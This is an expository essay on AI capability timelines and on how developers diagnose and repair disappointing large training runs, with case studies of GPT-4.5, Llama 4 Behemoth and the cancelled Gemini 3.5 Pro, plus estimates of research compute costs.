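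People also tend to compare AI with humans only when both have a chance of winning. A reader of Alexander's post pointed out that nobody organises contests between humans and computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. Computers went from useless to superhuman at arithmetic so quickly that the task rarely appears in discussions of crossing times. Leaving out tasks like arithmetic makes the average crossing look longer than it was.

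Another kind of selection makes recent crossings look shorter. If AI began to match beginners at some task in 2023, that task can appear on a 2026 list of completed crossings only if AI took three years or less. Tasks on which AI has stayed at the level of mediocre humans since 2023 aren't on the list yet. For example, METR found that newer models still design poor tests of AI. That task will join the list only when some model does it better than the best human experts, and nobody knows when that will be.

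The record is good evidence that AI can stay in the human range for decades, and strong evidence against assuming a quick crossing just because human brains are alike. It is weaker evidence about how long the next crossing will take, since compute grew slowly during most of the long ones. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, crossings should be shorter, but the results in mathematics and persuasion can't establish a general pattern, because the mathematics results cover only the top of the range and the persuasion results have no starting date.

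Grace recommended in 2013 that people rely more on competitions and on measurements planned before anyone knows the results. To apply this to crossing times, researchers could choose a varied set of tasks now, including ones that AI does badly, and test beginners, ordinary workers and leading experts on each. They could then record when AI passes each group and count the tasks on which it gets stuck.

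## What developers do when a scale-up falls short

When a large new model performs worse than expected, its developer usually looks for a fault, changes the design and trains again. How capable general AI turns out to be may therefore depend as much on these later changes as on the first large training run.

### Finding the fault

Developers check for mistakes first, because fixing one takes much less work than inventing a new design. A poor result can come from a bad idea, an error in the code that implements it or a faulty machine, and it is often hard to tell which. Researchers told the venture capital firm Amplify Partners that 30% to 80% of training runs fail, and they blamed brittle software and hardware more than bad ideas. That range comes from informal conversations and covers runs of all sizes.

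Ordinary programs often crash when something goes wrong, but a training run can carry on. Suppose a bug hides one word in every fifty from the model. Training adjusts the weights to predict as well as possible without those words, so the loss keeps falling, but not as far as it should. The finished model may work well only on a system with the same bug. Software can catch some of these silent errors by checking rules that should hold throughout training, such as that every chip has the same copy of the weights. One tool, TrainCheck, caught 18 of 20 known silent errors within one round of training.

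Developers also need to check the training data. Web text includes duplicates, garbled pages and copies of test questions. A model trained on those questions will score too well, so its developer may not discover how weak it is until customers start using it.

If no mistake turns up, the developer compares the final loss with the scaling-law forecast and tests the model on the work customers want it to do.

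| Final loss | Usefulness | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than forecast | Disappointing | Hidden bugs, damaged data, badly chosen settings, or a forecast that fails at this size |
| As forecast | Disappointing | Training data that lack the necessary skills, or too little training after pre-training |
| As forecast | Good, but too expensive | A more efficient design, or a smaller model that learns from the large one |

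Without this comparison, engineers could spend months looking for a bug when the model had learned all it could from its training data. The timing of the tests also matters. According to Amplify Partners, many teams leave slow tests until the end of training, when they can no longer trace a failure to its cause.

### Testing changes on small models

Once developers have a list of possible changes, they test them on small models using ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a design and keep the rest the same. In an invented example, a small model with a new data filter and a new kind of attention reaches a loss of 2.50. Its loss is 2.58 without the filter and 2.47 without the new attention, so the filter helps and the new attention hurts. The first result alone would not have shown this.

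Differences this small can also come from chance, so careful researchers train each version several times. They can't test every combination of changes, since ten optional changes allow 1,024. Some teams save compute by trying several ideas in one run, but then they can't tell which idea caused an improvement.

Automated architecture search uses a program to do this work. In 2017, Google researchers had a program search for a good network building block using pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. They stacked more copies of the block to make a large network, which set a record on ImageNet. This worked because blocks that did well on small pictures tended to do well on large ones. More recent systems search through code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score best. Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve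 had made one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

A fair test of a design also needs suitable hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The best rate for a small model is often too high for a large one. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and a training step raises every weight by 0.001. The unit's output rises by 1. In a network ten times as wide, the unit has 10,000 inputs and the same step raises its output by 10, which could wreck what the model has learned. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the rise back to 1.

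Hyperparameter transfer uses rules like this to carry settings from small models to large ones. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. Meta developed its own method, MetaP, for its Llama 4 models, and reported that settings transferred well between models of different width and depth, and between runs with different amounts of data.

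### Why a small success can fail at full size

Even with the right settings, a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or harm it. The benefit may shrink as models grow, or small models may be unable to do the task that would reveal a weakness. For example, if a design makes long arguments harder to follow, a model too small to follow any long argument will show no loss of ability.

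Data that suit a small model may not suit a large one. When Meta used examples to teach its Llama 4 models to answer questions, it discarded about half the examples for the smaller models but 95% for the largest, according to a Meta passage quoted in *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes.

Some faults are too rare to appear in a small test. Suppose a chip makes a harmful error once every million hours on average. A ten-day test on 1,000 chips uses 240,000 chip-hours and has about a 21% chance of producing the error at least once. A full run on 100,000 chips for a hundred days would produce it about 240 times.

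Developers therefore test promising changes on a series of models, each several times larger than the last. In this illustration, a developer starts with twenty changes and drops most of them during these tests.

| Compute per run, relative to the full run | Number of runs | Total cost, relative to the full run |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 20 | 2% |
| One hundredth | 5 | 5% |
| One tenth | 2 | 20% |
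| Full size | 1 | 100% |

The tests add 27% to the cost of the final run, and the last two tests account for most of that. A developer in a hurry has a reason to skip those two, although they give the best warning of problems at full size.

If a large run is already under way, the developer has to decide whether to continue, start again or give up on the design. Continuing makes sense if the fault is recent, because engineers can return to a saved copy from before it appeared. Otherwise, the developer should ignore the compute already used. If a run is 60% complete and a better design could reach the same result with 30% of the original compute, starting again takes less compute than finishing the remaining 40%. A developer can also salvage a disappointing model by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to match the larger one's predictions.

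### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it had called Orion internally, on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as the company's largest model yet and compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
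| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and testers preferred its answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 at science, mathematics and fixing software. Its price was about a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. OpenAI was unsure from the start whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and six weeks later it announced that it would withdraw the model.

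OpenAI hasn't published the loss it forecast for GPT-4.5 or the loss the model reached. In a recorded talk excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, members of the team described loss as predictable and attributed the model's common sense and feel for nuance to a small further reduction in loss. They gave no sign that the loss had missed its target. The model apparently fell short because lowering the loss no longer improved it enough in ways customers would pay for, now that a much cheaper method did better on hard problems.

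OpenAI spent about a year preparing for the run, including several large trial runs, but still started with unresolved problems. One was a crash that happened only once in every hundred or thousand steps. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the talk, quotes the team as saying that they voted on the likely cause and that the right answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in the summation function of PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, in code that few other users ran. Fixing it also solved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

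OpenAI also had trouble measuring progress, according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI tested the model on its own private code, which the model should never have seen. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) claim that the model seemed to be generalising unusually well until staff realised, partway through training, that some of this code was copied from public sources and the model had memorised it. OpenAI's staff confirmed in the talk that they used private code as a test, but the account of the leak comes from SemiAnalysis.

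The press reported other difficulties before the release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs and that both fell short of researchers' hopes. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck* relayed a claim by OpenAI employees that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, partly because of the quality of the training data. The explanation about data has some support on the record, since the team said in its talk that data had become a tighter limit than compute for some aspects of the model.

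OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training, but the methods behind reasoning models made the later training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep spending on later training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

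OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the experimental compute and the problems to train on, as well as the time, with rivals such as Anthropic ahead at programming. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to use the new methods at that scale. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, five months before GPT-4.5 came out, so it already had a new method before the public saw the old one's disappointing results.

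### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training. It had almost two trillion parameters and was a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token. About 288 billion parameters were active at a time, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Meta used 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations a second. If the model trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the data collection Meta described, and each token took about six operations per active parameter, the run needed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Those chips could do that in about seven weeks without interruption. Repeating the run would have been expensive but well within Meta's means.

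In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release of its Behemoth model until autumn or later. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) says the delay came because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Staff also questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release, according to Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*. Meta later abandoned the model because it performed poorly, according to the New York Times, as cited in the notes in *Llama 4*.

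Meta hasn't explained publicly what went wrong. Patel and colleagues give the most detailed account, which they present as their own belief. They think one mistake was chunked attention, which divides a text into blocks and, in most layers, lets the model relate each token only to earlier tokens in the same block. This greatly reduces computation. A text of 80,000 tokens has about 3.2 billion pairs of tokens to compare with full attention, but only a tenth as many with blocks of 8,000. However, the model can't relate the first token of each block to anything before it in those layers, so it may lose track of its reasoning when that reasoning continues from one block into the next. Patel and colleagues suspect that Meta lacked the tests of long reasoning that would have revealed this.

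Patel and colleagues also blame the way Behemoth assigned tokens to experts. The usual method sends each token to the experts that suit it best, which can leave some experts with too much work and others with too little. Meta began with a method in which each expert selects the tokens that suit it best from a large batch. This keeps all the chips busy during training, but a model in use produces one token at a time, so its experts have no large batch to select from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through training, and Patel's group believes this made the model clearly worse than if Meta had used that method throughout.

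Meta reportedly also switched its data during the run, from public collections of web pages to pages it had gathered itself. The team had not tested its methods for cleaning and deduplicating data at that scale, and it struggled to apply them. Patel and colleagues say that Meta adopted some design choices without proper ablations, and that nobody had the authority to choose between competing research plans.

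If they are right, Behemoth is weak evidence of a limit to scaling, because a better-tested model of the same size might have done well. It also shows that hyperparameter transfer, Meta's method for choosing good settings at any model size, can't make up for a design that fails at long reasoning. Meta still got some use from Behemoth, having used it as a teacher for Scout and Maverick, two smaller models it released in April.

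### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that the company would release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. Google never released it, and on 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that the company no longer planned to, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

The cancellation is therefore established, but its causes are uncertain. In July, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 relayed a Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule and fell short of Google's internal standards, especially at programming (*突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*). Google had updated the training data in late June to improve the model's programming, but the results were disappointing. The site also blamed bureaucracy, a shortage of compute and staff departures. By August, Google's best model ranked eighth among the leading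 developers' models on one index, according to SemiAnalysis figures in 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

None of this shows whether the model's loss missed its forecast. A late change of data can fail to help because the design is poor, because the new data are poor, or because the change came too late. From the reports, Google seems to have judged the model largely by one commercially important ability, and a model could fall short on that ability even if it were better than most people at most things.

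Google replaced it with Gemini 4 Argon, which is larger than its earlier Pro models. Google says Argon is comparable to the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on important programming and security tests. The failure led to a delay of a few months and a bigger model, while Google's rivals continued to advance.

In all three cases, the developers seem to have judged the disappointing model against its predecessors, its price and its rivals, and there is no sign that any of them asked whether it had reached human level. A developer could therefore be disappointed by a model within the human range and work to improve it, just as it could with one below that range.

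### What experiments cost

Developers spend far more on experiments than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this with spending at two smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they went public.

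| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released. So only part of this money paid for the kind of diagnosis and testing that follows a failure.

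These shares are estimates. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest figures give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. OpenAI's total came from investor documents that included a projection for the last months of the year. The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

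A developer that spends a tenth of its research budget on final training runs can afford to repeat one that fails. Time is likely to be the harder constraint, since a large run takes months and the developer needs to test the replacement before starting it.

### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents could shorten this work by writing code, running ablations and checking the results. Amplify Partners doubts that automating ideas and code alone would speed up progress much. Researchers already have thousands of untested ideas, and the bottleneck is designing sound experiments, getting them to run and working out why they failed.

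Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene.

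These are large changes in half a year, but the companies are describing their own products by measures they chose. The outside test by Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering in a research project but were poor at judging which ideas deserved more work. That weakness would matter a great deal after a failed scale-up. An agent that can run a hundred ablations overnight will save its developer months if it chooses good ones, but it may give up on a sound design because of a bug.

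### Skipping human level on the second attempt

A repair can raise a model's level much more abruptly than ordinary growth in compute does. Suppose a developer's largest training run fails, and its researchers then find a design that is 30 times more efficient. If they repeat the run on the same chips for the same length of time, training compute stays the same, but effective compute rises at once by a factor of 30, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

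If the human range is one order of magnitude wide, a scale-up of about 1.5 orders can be enough to skip it. If the failed model was 0.2 orders short of matching a beginner, the new one is about 1.3 orders above the beginner's level and 0.3 above the best human's. If the failed model was 0.8 orders short, the new one lands inside the human range, and if it was 2 orders short, the new one is still worse than a beginner.

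A careful developer would test the new design on smaller models first. The table shows the case in which the failed model was 0.2 orders of magnitude short.

| Size of the test, relative to the full run | Effective compute, relative to a beginner's level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1.7 orders below | Below the human range |
| One hundredth | 0.7 orders below | Below |
| One tenth | 0.3 orders above | Inside |
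| Full size | 1.3 orders above | Above |

The smallest test model has only 3% of the failed model's effective compute, so it will probably do worse than that model. The developer can see that the new design beats the old one at the same size, but not that the full model will surpass every human. The small test warns the developer of this only if small models already show some of the ability, for example through occasional successes that become steadily more frequent as models grow. Otherwise the first warning comes from the test at a tenth of full size, which costs far more. In this example, human-level AI exists only as a test model that the developer uses for a few weeks and never releases.

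The table is based on the assumption that the new design is 30 times more efficient at every size. If its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, the jump from the last test to the full model will be even larger. Fixing a serious bug could have a similar effect. If the bug had wasted nine tenths of the training compute, fixing it would increase effective compute tenfold.

A developer can also use efficiency gains to save money. By Epoch AI's rough figures, reasoning methods made pre-training about ten times more productive, and OpenAI used much of that gain to build a cheaper model instead of the most capable one it could. Epoch AI also found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. The calculation above therefore shows what a redesign makes possible,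 but market pressure may lead developers to take smaller steps.

### How long a missing idea might take

Developers can use small models and scaling ladders to improve methods that researchers have already thought of. If every known method stalls below human level, progress depends on how soon someone has a new idea.

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had said that pre-training would end, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning to an "age of research". He described the years from 2012 to 2020 as an earlier age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by making them bigger. He expected researchers to go back to trying many different ideas, but with far bigger computers than before. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

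Some people expect the next method much sooner, and OpenAI's experience partly supports them. Its reasoning models arrived before GPT-4.5 and improved quickly. SemiAnalysis also rejects Sutskever's comparison of data to fossil fuel, because companies can pay people to produce more data. Three suppliers of expert-made data and training problems each now have over $1 billion in annual revenue. AI has also attracted a lot of money and talent, and a company that found a way past a stall would gain an enormous advantage.

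But reasoning models are a favourable example, because they combined techniques researchers already had: reinforcement learning, language models and step-by-step working. An idea that nobody has yet could take much longer. The transformer came in 2017, twenty years after the LSTM, the leading earlier design for processing language. Researchers in 1997 also lacked the computers to make good use of a transformer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay was due to the missing idea and how much to the hardware.

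The two sides disagree mainly about whether more effort would bring the idea sooner. Suppose the idea is equally likely to turn up in any month, with an average wait of ten years. The chance of finding it within two years is then 18%. If running three times as many experiments tripled the monthly chance of discovery, the two-year chance would rise to 45%. If the extra experiments only explored variations on familiar designs, it would stay at 18%, however many agents and chips developers used.

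If developers kept building data centres while they waited for a new idea, they would have even more spare compute when they found it. The first model to use the idea could then overshoot the human range, as Byrnes expects, so a long wait would not make a mediocre system more likely.
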